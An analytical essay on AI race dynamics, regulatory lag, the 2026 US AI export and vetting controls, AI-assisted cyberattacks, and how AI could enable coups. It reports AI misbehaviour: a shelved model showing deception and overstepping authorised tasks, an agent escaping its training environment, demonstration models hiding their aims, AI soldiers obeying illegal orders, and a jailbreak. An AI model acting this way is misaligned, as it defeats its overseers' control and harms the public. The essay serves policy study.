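Overtaking pays when s − Δ is greater than s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > Δ/e. The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing, so it chooses

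s = Δ/e, or s = 1 if Δ/e is more than 1.

With a gap of 0.1 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety level is 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80 percent. The leader can't be more careful because the follower would then have a reason to undercut it. If the leader tried a safety level of 0.6, the follower could win with a level just under 0.5. Winning would be worth about 0.5 to the follower, while letting the leader win would be worth only 0.3. So the follower cuts its precautions, and the leader cuts its own to stay ahead, until the leader reaches 0.2. At that point the follower would get 0.1 either way, so it has no reason to cut further.

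The table gives the chance of disaster for other values.

| Gap between the teams | Enmity 0.25 | Enmity 0.5 | Enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 60% | 80% | 90% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 40% | 70% |

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the race is safest when no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. For two teams with an enmity of 0.5 and capabilities anywhere between 0 and 1, the chance of disaster is zero if neither team knows either capability, because neither has a particular reason to gamble. The chance is 56 percent if each team knows only its own capability, and 42 percent if each knows both. If capabilities can range from 0 to 2, so that cutting precautions matters less, the last two figures become 19 and 23 percent. Telling rivals how advanced you are can therefore make the race safer or more dangerous.

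These percentages are not forecasts, because nobody can measure enmity or place real companies on a scale from 0 to 1. Armstrong and colleagues say they left out several complications, including uncertainty about capabilities, enmity that varies between teams, and a race that unfolds over time. They also assume that precautions always slow a team down. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *ai arms race* argued that developers may need some kinds of safety for their AI to work in the real world, and suggested adding a government regulator. The model also leaves out customers who could leave, sabotage, and small accidents that might teach a team to be careful.

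The model leaves out politics, which is its most important omission for a question about political power. In the model, a disaster is an AI project that goes wrong, so a working AI counts as a success even if its owner then uses it to take over the country.

As a remedy, Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust between teams and encouraging them to merge, since fewer teams usually means less risk in the model. But a single merged team would have no rival of similar strength to resist it if its leaders tried to seize power. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, a statement from November 2026, argues that commercial competition helps prevent a concentration of power. OpenAI has an obvious interest in saying so, but the point is sound, and a race can protect against a monopoly even while it makes AI less safe.

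### What players did in 43 simulated races

Intelligence Rising is a role-playing game about a race to build advanced AI. Players form four teams, usually representing the US and Chinese governments and two technology companies. Each turn represents two years. In a turn, each team chooses up to two policies and what AI research to do, and can keep its choices secret. A facilitator decides what happens, often by rolling dice.

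*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 games that three facilitators ran between September 2020 and July 2024. Five took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members worry about AI. The other games usually had 8 to 12 players, from groups such as university courses, think tanks, student societies and AI companies. At least 39 games included people who worked in AI development or governance or were training to.

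Companies in the games often told governments that safety was important while neglecting it in their own research. Governments were slow and mostly reacted to harms that had already appeared. In quite a few games, the losing side attacked the leader near the end. Teams in a few games agreed to slow down or to develop AI jointly, but usually at least one team secretly broke the agreement. In almost every game, the facilitator asked the team about to deploy the most advanced AI whether it wanted to wait because of safety concerns, and none did.

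Late in the games, governments often tried to nationalise AI companies or form partnerships with them. In China this tended to give the state control, but in the United States the company often kept the final decision about deploying the AI while the government supplied military protection. Players also resisted the idea that one company could become rich enough to control the future. The facilitators suspected that this might be a failure of imagination and mentioned the East India Company, which came to rule Bengal.

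These games are weak evidence about real governments and companies. The same three people helped design the game, ran it and interpreted the results, and they kept standard written records of only 17 games. They also designed the rules so that companies would race ahead and cause problems unless governments acted early, which makes that outcome unsurprising. Players who know that the game is about to end have little reason to be patient, and their mistakes do no real harm.

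We can learn especially little about checks on power from the game, because no team plays a court or a legislature, and a dice roll can stand in for opposition in Congress. The games show that informed people, many of whom already worried about AI safety, are tempted to cut corners in a race, but not whether other institutions would stop them from doing so.

### Rivalry between states

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that the first state to build superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental tasks, might gain complete dominance over its rivals. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. Leaders who believed this argument could accept a 10 percent or greater chance of losing control of the AI if the alternative was letting an enemy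 win. The paper compares this to the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". In the race model, that attitude corresponds to an enmity above 1, which Armstrong and colleagues did not analyse. By contrast, before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton would accept no more than a three in a million chance of igniting the atmosphere.

Hendrycks and colleagues think rivals would try to stop a state from winning such a race. They expect spying first, then secret sabotage, such as tampering with a model's training, then open cyberattacks on data centres or power plants, and possibly missile strikes. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and think it already describes relations between the AI superpowers.

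A US congressional commission has recommended a new Manhattan Project to build highly advanced AI. Hendrycks and colleagues object that satellites could easily find the site and that China would try to stop the project before it succeeded. If they are right, the threat of sabotage should discourage governments from centralising AI development in one programme.

Relying on this deterrence would be a mistake, though, because deterrence works best when everyone can tell that someone has crossed a line. A nuclear explosion is unmistakable, but a data centre training a dangerous system may look much like one running a chatbot. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend inspections and clear warnings partly for this reason. The record of attacks on rivals' nuclear programmes is also mixed. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and the Stuxnet computer worm damaged Iran's nuclear facilities. But when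 the United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, it held back, and China tested a bomb in 1964. States may be less willing to attack a great power than a weaker country.

A standoff based on sabotage could also weaken checks on power at home. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that cyberattacks on training runs are easier to hide because the runs are unpredictable. False accusations of sabotage would be harder to detect for the same reason. If a president said that a foreign power had wrecked the country's most important AI project, few people outside the project could tell an attack from an ordinary bug. Courts and legislators would have to decide whether to allow emergency powers on evidence they could not easily check. A leader could then fake a foreign attack, as in Forethought's scenario, without any damage that the public could see.

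The paper's advice on military AI involves a similar trade-off. Hendrycks and colleagues say that armed forces increasingly need AI in command systems to keep up with their rivals, but warn that human supervision could shrink to a reflexive click of "accept, accept, accept". They think human approval matters more for severe or escalatory attacks than for every minor engagement. They are mainly worried about a "flash war", in which a small AI error leads to destructive retaliation before anyone can step in. Reflexive approval would also matter in a coup, because an officer who approves hundreds of recommendations a day may not notice that one of them is an illegal order to surround parliament.

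### Restraint in 2026

No team in Intelligence Rising delayed its most advanced AI over safety, but in September 2026 a real company delayed a less consequential product. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, after the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model does what its developers and users intend. Reuters, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), reported more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks. The delay was short, as OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

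That September OpenAI also paused the training and testing of its most capable models, after an AI agent escaped from its closed training environment. The company says the pause came "at a real competitive cost" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

The simple race model does not explain these decisions well, because OpenAI had close rivals and still slowed down. One possible reason is that many safety failures hurt the company itself. If it sells a deceptive model, it may lose customers and face lawsuits long before any global disaster. This risk partly offsets the pressure to race, but it is weaker for AI that companies use only internally. It may be weaker still for military AI, whose failures a government can keep secret.

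On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. Companies could raise the limits as safety methods improved. Altman and Brockman want shared rules so that cautious companies do not fall behind, which is evidence that they feel pressure to be less cautious. One would also expect such a proposal from a company that had just lost time to its rivals. Constantin notes that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

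OpenAI suggested measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed that each company promise not to pass certain scores until it was better at understanding and monitoring what its AI does. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own figures and offered to work on shared measures, but raised serious objections to relying on perplexity.

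Developers first train a model to predict text, and then use reinforcement learning, which rewards it for good answers and successful actions. Perplexity measures only how well the model predicts text. By Kaplan's figures, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 are equally good at this, but score 127 and 142.5 on an index of overall capability that Anthropic uses. A limit on perplexity alone might therefore lead companies to do more reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. Kaplan also thinks the measure is easy to game. And because each company tests its models on its own private code, scores from OpenAI and Anthropic are not comparable.

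Publishing the scores also has a drawback. Pachocki acknowledged that it "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). In the race model, a clearer picture can raise or lower the danger. But real companies, unlike those in the model, can make agreements. They could not enforce a limit without some shared way to measure progress, so the information is probably worth sharing.

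The exchange is encouraging because two fierce competitors published sensitive data and discussed how to slow down, but so far it has produced no binding limit on either company. In Intelligence Rising, agreements often failed because teams cheated. A real agreement would need inspectors or government controls on model releases to prevent cheating.

### Pressure from China and from cheap models

The United States and China show no sign of reaching a comparable agreement. On 8 September three US security agencies accused six Chinese AI companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of copying American models on an "industrial scale", as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...* (2026). The alleged method was distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic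 forbid customers to use it to build competing models.

Distillation can narrow the gap between the leader and the follower. In the race model, if the gap shrinks from 0.3 to 0.1 and enmity stays at 0.5, the leader's safety level falls from 0.6 to 0.2. Public accusations may also increase enmity. But it isn't clear how much distillation has helped China. Reuters's *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* (2026) quotes a US official who said Washington considered it the main reason for the narrowing gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one of several factors.

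More hopefully, if rivals can copy much of the front-runner's progress within months, coming first is worth less. A country would also find it harder to turn a temporary lead into permanent dominance, which the last step of the argument from disorder requires. Leaders who understood this might be less willing to gamble on winning. But they might instead become more secretive, which would make it harder for legislators to know what was going on.

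Cheap models add commercial pressure. Several of the best Chinese models have open weights, so anyone can download and run them. A report on 20 November by the Republican chairs of two House committees named Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor among the American companies that use Chinese models. The chairs' recommendations include keeping these models out of federal contract work and developing American alternatives, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). Amazon released one such alternative, Ergo, on 1 December. It passed 65 percent of the tasks in Amazon's coding test, compared with 85 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, but cost a tenth as much, according to The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026).

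These models mostly compete on price and are some months behind the best American ones, so they put less pressure on safety at the frontier than a rival of equal ability would. But they make restraint harder, because if OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to stop at a certain level, companies outside the agreement could catch up and take their customers. Developers also can't withdraw a model that people have already downloaded. However, models that anyone can run make it harder for a single company or government to keep powerful AI to itself.

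The committee report is also a small piece of evidence against the fear that a race keeps legislators uninformed. Members of Congress found out which companies used Chinese models and published recommendations. They would find it much harder to investigate a secret military programme.

The pressure to race looks stronger than the restraint. OpenAI did pause, but those were one company's decisions, and it could reverse them. The proposed limits have no inspectors or penalties, and no Chinese company has agreed to them. Every American developer can also cite rivalry with China as a reason not to wait.

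There is much less evidence that this pressure has already weakened checks on power. The events of 2026 mostly concern how companies test and sell AI, and cutting corners there does not by itself leave an army unsure who is in command. The danger would be much greater if governments moved their most advanced AI into secret programmes or gave it military authority before settling whose orders it must obey. An agreement that included Chinese developers and was enforced through inspections would be a good reason to worry less.

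## Are laws, regulators and public services keeping up with AI?

An agreement to slow the race would need inspectors, who would need a law that lets them in, and laws take time. *Regulatory lag* is the time between when a capability or harm appears and when a working rule deals with it. The argument from disorder depends on this lag, because its third step is that AI will cause serious trouble before institutions adapt.

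Slow adaptation to AI matters for seizures of power when it leaves courts, regulators or armies unable to apply existing laws, or lets public harm build up until governments fall. Much of the lag is unrelated to seizures of power. For example, a late rule on chatbots in toys won't help anyone overthrow a government, and no country needs a new law to make it illegal to surround parliament with drones.

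### Twelve years for one rule

Regulatory lag is the time it takes for somebody to notice a problem, officials to understand it, legislators to agree on a rule, and somebody to enforce it. The European Union's AI Act, the most ambitious AI law so far, includes rules for software that screens job applicants, and their history shows how long each step can take.

By 2015 Amazon had realised that an experimental recruiting program was marking down women who applied for technical jobs. The program had learned from ten years of CVs, most of them from men. The public found out in October 2018, when Reuters reported it. In February 2020 the European Commission published a white paper that treated recruitment software as a high-risk use of AI. The Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and it came into force in August 2024.

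Even then, companies had two more years before they had to check such software for biased data, keep records of its decisions and have people oversee it. In July 2026 the EU extended that deadline. According to *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (Liu, 2026), these duties now begin on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI in products that already need safety approval, they begin on 2 August 2028.

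| Part of the lag | Start | End | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing | Amazon sees the bias, 2015 | Reuters reports it, October 2018 | About 3 years |
| Understanding | October 2018 | White paper, February 2020 | 1 year 4 months |
| Agreeing a rule | February 2020 | Act in force, August 2024 | 4 years 6 months |
| Enforcing it | August 2024 | Duties begin, December 2027 | 3 years 4 months |

The total is about twelve years, though the starting date is debatable. In 1988 Britain's Commission for Racial Equality found that a London medical school's computer program had discriminated against women and applicants with non-European names. The commission dealt with the case under ordinary discrimination law, which shows that existing law can apply even where there is no specific rule on AI.

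The European Commission proposed the delay to the AI Act in November 2025, largely because the technical standards that companies were supposed to follow weren't ready. The EU agreed the delay in less than eight months, compared with more than three years for the Act itself. The amending law appeared in the EU's official journal nine days before the original deadline.

The lag can be shorter when a law is already in progress. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, 19 months after the Commission drafted the Act. Legislators then added duties for the makers of general-purpose models, and these duties took effect in August 2025, less than three years after ChatGPT's release.

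The December 2027 date also covers some AI that helps judges, some police systems and AI designed to influence elections, all of which matter more to a seizure of power than hiring software does. The 2024 text gave public authorities until August 2030 to comply for high-risk systems they already use. The largest gap is that the Act exempts AI used only for military, defence or national security purposes, with no date set for this to end. The Act therefore doesn't settle whose orders an army's drones should follow.

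### What counts as a response

Shaoshan Liu directs research at an institute in Shenzhen on embodied AI, meaning robots and other machines that use AI to act in the physical world. Liu thinks companies may install these machines faster than governments can see what is happening and respond, and considers this a deeper risk than the job losses most people worry about. Liu has proposed a way to measure the delay in governments' response.

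Liu separates three lags:

- *Observational lag* is the time until the effects become visible. In a warehouse, robots might take over moving the goods while people carry on picking and packing. Nobody loses a job at first, so the unemployment figures don't change, although hours and wages may.
- *Institutional lag* is the time between a confirmed warning and a real response.
- *Distributive lag* is the time until help reaches the workers and regions that have lost out.

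Under Liu's definition, the institutional lag ends only with a new enforceable duty, a formal investigation, a funded programme or actual support. Speeches and early consultations do not count, so the Commission's 2020 white paper did not end the lag.

Liu suggests that companies report what they install and that governments agree in advance on what will trigger a response. For example, officials might have to review a warehouse operator if its robots' working hours rose by more than 20 percent in a year while human hours on the same tasks fell by more than 10 percent. The figures are illustrative, and Liu expects some companies to game them. But the idea is good, because agreeing on a rule was the slowest part of the EU's process, and with triggers governments would do this before a crisis.

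Liu does not measure how long any of these lags is today. Liu worries about robots that run on general AI models and can switch between tasks, but these are mostly still in research or pilot projects. Factories had 177 industrial robots per 10,000 employees worldwide in 2024, but most of those are older machines built for narrow jobs. The paper is therefore a forecast. Its title also overstates its argument, which is that lag makes other harms worse, not that lag always does more damage than they do.

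Liu discusses two historical examples of political breakdown, late Tsarist Russia and Weimar Germany, but warns that such cases "do not establish a simple causal path from technological change to political breakdown". In both countries, slow institutions were one cause among several, alongside war and repression in Russia and tight budgets and social conflict in Germany. Liu says the two cases are included because they are clear illustrations, not because breakdown is the usual result. They therefore can't show how often slow institutions lead to breakdown.

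The German case suggests that the most dangerous part of the lag comes in agreeing on a response, after the problem has been noticed and understood. Germany had created a national system of unemployment insurance in 1927, two years before the slump, and its officials knew roughly how many people were out of work. But in March 1930 the governing coalition broke up over how to pay for the insurance. Hindenburg's advisers already wanted a government that depended less on parliament, and the break-up gave them their chance. The economic shock helped to create this opening because the parties, though they could all see the shock, could not agree on what to do.

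In a milder case, the Dutch tax authority began using a program in 2013 that scored claims for childcare benefits by their risk of fraud or error. Officials wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters and demanded large sums back. The national ombudsman criticised the authority's conduct in 2017, but the government did not resign over the scandal until January 2021, and many parents then waited years for compensation. Harsh laws and officials' decisions probably caused more of the harm than the software did. The fall of a government is one of the warning signs of a coup in Gassebner and colleagues' data, but here an election followed within about two months, and the prime minister, Mark Rutte, stayed in office.

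### The US controls of 2026

The United States has no law like the EU's AI Act, but in June 2026 it took two of the world's most advanced AI models off the market in one evening.

On 2 June, after Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking abilities, in April, President Donald Trump signed an executive order on AI security. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), published in the Federal Register, sets up a voluntary arrangement in which developers let the government examine their most capable models for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" get them. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, according to Lawfare. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using a classified test of their hacking ability. The order expressly does not authorise compulsory licensing of AI models. OpenAI and Anthropic both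 welcomed the order.

Ten days later the Commerce Department used a different power to bar Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (Fortune, 2026). The ban applied even to foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees, because US export law can treat sharing technology with a foreigner as an export. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the directive arrived at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June. The company switched both models off for all customers, saying this was the only way to be sure of complying.

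Anthropic said the letter did not explain the security concern in detail. It believed that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a trick for getting past a model's safeguards. According to the company, the jailbreak had exposed only a few minor software flaws that other public models could also find. Anthropic had an interest in playing the problem down, and the government has not published its evidence.

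The government then turned to OpenAI, which agreed to its request to release GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners on 26 June. The administration cleared a wider launch in early July. On 30 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told Anthropic that it no longer needed a licence, ending an 18-day standoff, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). The models were back online on 1 July.

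Officials finished the voluntary AI vetting framework around the end of July. They showed it to selected companies on 4 August, but the White House had no plans to publish it, Forlini (2026) reported in Fortune. The framework would exempt lower-cost open models, according to Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026). Semafor reported that more than two dozen organisations from the left and the right had asked the government to release the text.

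On 1 September the campaign group Protect Democracy sued the government under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a right to see many government records. The group wanted the government's AI testing framework, the names of the companies taking part and the framework's legal basis (Allen 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). The two sides reached an agreement that month, but The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported in November that the government had since declined to produce the key documents.

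Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarises the government's letter of 30 October. Officials had found 30 records, 60 pages in all, and withheld every page. They said disclosure could gravely damage national security, and also cited commercial secrets and the confidentiality of presidential advice. One record is the seven-page framework itself. Another 28 are messages telling AI companies which trusted partners could have early access. The last, which the government lists as covering the legal authority, is a draft of the executive order. The published order disclaims any power to license models.

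In the most recent step, on 4 December, AI companies agreed with the White House to set minimum standards for oversight by 31 January 2027 and to hire an outside auditor, according to Sputnik's *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026). Sputnik is a Russian state outlet, so its account may be unreliable. An auditor would be the first regular outside check in this system, but a weak one if the companies choose the auditor and write the standards themselves.

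### Fast action or unchecked power?

One can read the June 2026 episode as proof that a state can keep up with AI. The government saw a possible danger, acted to stop it within hours and lifted the ban less than three weeks later. The action may also have been right. Even the Center for American Progress' fiercely critical *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* concedes that the controls on Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

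But the government was fast partly because it skipped steps. It did not need a new rule, because Congress had given the Commerce Department wide powers over exports years earlier. It also may not have understood the problem very well. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, complained that officials had done no preparatory work and hired none of the necessary experts. PYMNTS quotes him calling the result an "opaque, almost vibes-based system".

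Critics on both sides of American politics hold the second reading, that the president gained control over a vital technology with very little oversight. The left-leaning Center for American Progress and *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, both describe the arrangement as licensing in practice. Conner (2026) points out in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders still don't know which models the framework covers or whether companies may share those models with foreign governments.

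As an example of possible abuse, the Center for American Progress says a president could secretly name the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election and leave out its Democratic counterpart. There is no evidence this has happened, but the list of partners is among the withheld records, so voters could not find out.

Courts offer some protection. Just Security argues that judges would quickly block a compulsory permit system that no statute supported. But somebody has to sue, and a company that needs the government's goodwill for its next release has good reason not to. Anthropic objected publicly but complied the same evening. The courts have had a small success with Protect Democracy's lawsuit, which forced the government to list what it is withholding, though the contents remain secret.

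Both readings are partly right, but neither describes institutional disorder, because everyone knew who had given the order. The president's standing access grew, however, because the White House now influences which companies can release their best models and which customers get them first. A leader who later wanted to exploit a crisis would already have that influence. The episode therefore weakens the claim that states can't act in time, but it adds to the worry about an executive coup.

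Anthropic and the Center for American Progress both want Congress to replace the arrangement with a law. The centre would let a president restrict a model temporarily, but would require disclosure and court review, and possibly let Congress overrule the decision. These conditions would remove most of the arrangement's secrecy without slowing decisions much.

### Rules that a successor can learn

Andrew Peterson, a political scientist in France, argues in *AI Governance under Political Turnover* (2026) that clear written procedures carry a different risk. When a government uses AI to help make decisions, the AI's output is often uncertain, but officials need a yes or no that they can defend in court. So they add a layer of thresholds, checklists and records that either passes a proposed action or flags it for review. Peterson calls the boundary between actions that pass and actions that are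 flagged the *alignment surface*.

An AI-based review system makes abuse easier to spot, but the next government inherits it and may have worse intentions. That government can submit a draft order, see whether the system flags it, and change the wording until something harmful passes. A new leader who wanted to turn an ordinary regulator against political opponents would have to persuade many officials to bend the rules, and any of them might refuse or tell a journalist. The AI system would handle thousands of cases without refusing, and it would write a plausible justification for each one.

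Peterson's model makes this precise. Let q be the chance that one attempt passes review, does real damage to the checks on power and survives long enough to matter. If the leader can make M attempts at each of N decision points, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − q)^(M × N).

Suppose q, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, is 1 in 1,000, and the leader can make 20 attempts at each decision point. The chance that at least one attempt succeeds is 18 percent with 10 decision points and 86 percent with 100. New uses of AI that may each look harmless can therefore make abuse very likely when combined. Safeguards that allow only two attempts at each point would bring the chance with 100 points back down to 18 percent.

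In the model, standardised rules deter open lawbreaking, mostly in the early stages, but make quiet abuse easier by making the system more predictable. The table uses invented numbers to illustrate the chance that checks on power fail once a would-be autocrat is in office.

| Standardisation | Open abuse succeeds | Quiet abuse succeeds | At least one succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 5% | 53% |
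| Moderate | 15% | 25% | 36% |
| Full | 10% | 40% | 46% |

Some standardisation is much better than none, but full standardisation makes things worse. In the model, better records for judges and legislators always reduce the risk, and the danger comes from giving insiders a stable target to practise on. Besides limiting the number of attempts, Peterson suggests separating the people who review an action from those who carry it out, and making it quicker to challenge and reverse a bad decision.

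The leader Peterson describes does not need a crisis, so the argument is mainly about democratic backsliding. Disorder is relevant because it can increase the pressure to automate. A government short of money or staff may put AI into many offices before building safeguards, because the savings are immediate, while independent reviewers need laws and budgets. Even after the pressure passes, a later democratic government may repair only part of the system because rebuilding it is expensive. An emergency could therefore leave a country easier to subvert years after it ended.

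This result comes from a mathematical model that isn't based on real cases, and it depends on how open the law is to interpretation. If clearer rules removed enough of the ambiguity, quiet abuse would become harder and the danger could disappear. The effect should also be weaker where AI only advises officials.

The US framework has almost the opposite fault, because hardly anyone outside the government and a few companies can read it. Judges and legislators therefore can't use it to catch abuse, but a later president would still inherit it. On the day Trump signed the order, Kristian Stout of the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) warned that the review process could give future administrations too much leverage over AI developers (ICLE, *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails*, 2026).

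### The cyberattacks of autumn 2026

Institutions faced a test that autumn, when criminals and other attackers began using AI agents on a large scale. On 24 November Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" in attacks since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). Attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to better ones. The White House framework reportedly exempts cheap open models of this kind.

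The centre added that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not new in kind, and that good security practice would have stopped nearly all the attacks it had seen. Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches through unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). It had received fewer than 200 a month in the spring, so the daily rate was at least seven times higher. AI was probably involved in many of these cases, but not all.

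The most alarming case began when security researchers using OpenAI and Google models found two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs an estimated 70 percent of websites. PHP's developers released emergency fixes on 21 October, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches...* (2026). Word of the flaws had leaked early, and many people feared that attackers would use AI to break into websites before they were patched. The BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026). Five days after the release, attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had left vulnerable, but there were no reports of mass attacks, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026).

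The backlog of software flaws is a less visible problem. By mid-November, researchers and companies had recorded more than 100,000 flaws in 2026, over twice the total for 2025, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026). Attackers exploit only about 1.4 percent of them, but that share has hardly changed, which implies that the number of exploited flaws has roughly doubled, from fewer than 700 to about 1,400.

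AI finds software flaws faster than people fix them. Anthropic keeps a public list of flaws that its AI has found. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) describes a critical review that counted 217 flaws marked as fixed on the list and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers, a repair rate of about 4 percent. Some of the unfixed flaws may be minor or recently reported, and some repairs may be missing from the list. But many maintainers are volunteers, and an AI system can send them reports much faster than they can read them. Large companies are coping better. Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October alone, more than in any full year before 2026, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026).

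Of the four parts of regulatory lag, noticing problems has become very fast, but fixing them has not. The response to the PHP flaws came mostly from programmers, security firms and website owners. New law played little part, and government agencies mainly counted attacks and issued warnings.

The attacks fell far short of institutional disorder as defined here. Some websites restricted access for a while, and regulators received many more reports than usual. But courts and legislatures kept working, nobody disputed who was in charge of any country, and the US midterm elections went ahead on 3 November.

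But it was a fairly easy test. Most of the attacks used known methods, and the worst-case flaw was revealed by researchers who wanted to fix it. A harder test would be an attack on the systems that count votes or carry military orders, while the country was already arguing about who had won an election. Even brief control of those systems might be enough if it made officers and judges doubt the information they received from them.

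### When a late response is too late

Crises can also speed up reform. In 1956 two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon, killing 128 people, and two years later Congress created a federal aviation agency. Congress passed sweeping new financial rules in 2010, less than two years after the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed. The attacks of autumn 2026 could have a similar effect, by persuading companies to update old software and governments to pay for maintenance. If AI causes many small shocks before a large one, institutions may be better prepared for the large one than they are now. This is a serious objection to the argument from disorder, and it is probably right for most of the harms AI might cause.

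The argument that institutions can reform after a disaster is less convincing for seizures of power. Congress could respond to a plane crash two years late because the crash had not affected its ability to pass laws, but a successful coup removes or intimidates the people who would have to write the new rules. Reform can also fail when shocks arrive faster than repairs, as may now be happening with software flaws, or when it creates powers that the next leader can misuse.

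South Korea's parliament was able to end martial law overnight in 2024 because the constitution already gave it that power. If members had needed to devise and agree on such a rule that night, they would almost certainly have failed. Likewise, rules about who commands military AI during a disputed succession are of little use unless the army and the courts have accepted them before the dispute begins.

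## Who could use a period of disorder, and would it help or hinder them?

A country could go through a disputed succession with no agreed rules for its military AI and come to no harm if nobody was in a position to exploit the lack of rules. The most obvious candidates to exploit it are leaders already in office, the heads of AI companies, and AI systems acting against their developers' wishes. Disorder would weaken the people who might stop these actors, but it could also cut the actors off from things they need.

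### What advanced AI could give a usurper

In Forethought's study of AI-enabled coups, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar identify three risk factors. All three depend on AI that beats the best human experts at tasks such as weapons design, strategy and hacking. In April 2025, the study described this level of ability as far beyond the AI of the time. Since then, AI has probably come closest to it in hacking, with models such as Mythos.

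The first risk factor is a workforce or army loyal to one person. Unlike soldiers and officials, AI systems could obey a single leader without question. Such loyalty could arise without a plot. In one of the study's scenarios, an army facing a foreign rival buys robot soldiers and trains them to follow both the law and the head of state. Nobody decides which takes priority when the two conflict, so the robots will carry out some illegal orders.

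A leader with such a force could use it even in a calm year. Disorder would mainly help the leader acquire the force, because wars and emergencies reduce scrutiny. The dangerous crisis might therefore end years before the seizure of power.

The second factor is hidden loyalty. An AI system could appear to serve an army or a ministry while secretly working for someone else. According to the study, the likeliest culprit is an executive at a leading AI company, whose systems might pass the loyalty on to later systems they help build. Researchers have already built demonstration models that hide their aims until they can act on them. In the study's assessment, however, such deception was basic and easy to detect in 2025, and building it into a prominent model took so much technical work that someone would probably notice. That protection weakens if AI takes over the work, though detection methods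 may improve too. Hidden loyalty doesn't require disorder, and calm may even help, because the plan depends on governments continuing to buy and trust the company's products.

The third factor is exclusive access to the strongest systems. If many groups have powerful AI, they can keep each other in check, but according to the study, access will probably narrow. Rising costs could drive out smaller developers, AI that speeds up its own development could put one company far ahead, and a government might merge the remaining projects. Inside a company, executives might keep the best versions for themselves. A group with exclusive access would need disorder only if its lead were too small to defeat a working state.

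No company has an enormous lead today, but there are few strong competitors. By April 2025 only Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had ever topped the rankings on GPQA Diamond, a difficult science test, and the same three make the strongest public models at the end of 2026.

### Leaders in office

Leaders in office are best placed to use a period of disorder, because they need the least help. Most executive coups attempted between 1945 and 2020 succeeded without advanced AI. A president can declare an emergency and, as commander-in-chief, has a respectable reason to insist that military AI obey presidential orders.

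The record of democratic backsliding suggests that disorder is useful to such a leader but not essential. AI could matter more when people have to carry out an order. In South Korea in 2024, some of the security forces hesitated to enforce President Yoon's declaration of martial law, which gave parliament time to vote against it, whereas machines loyal to him would not have hesitated.

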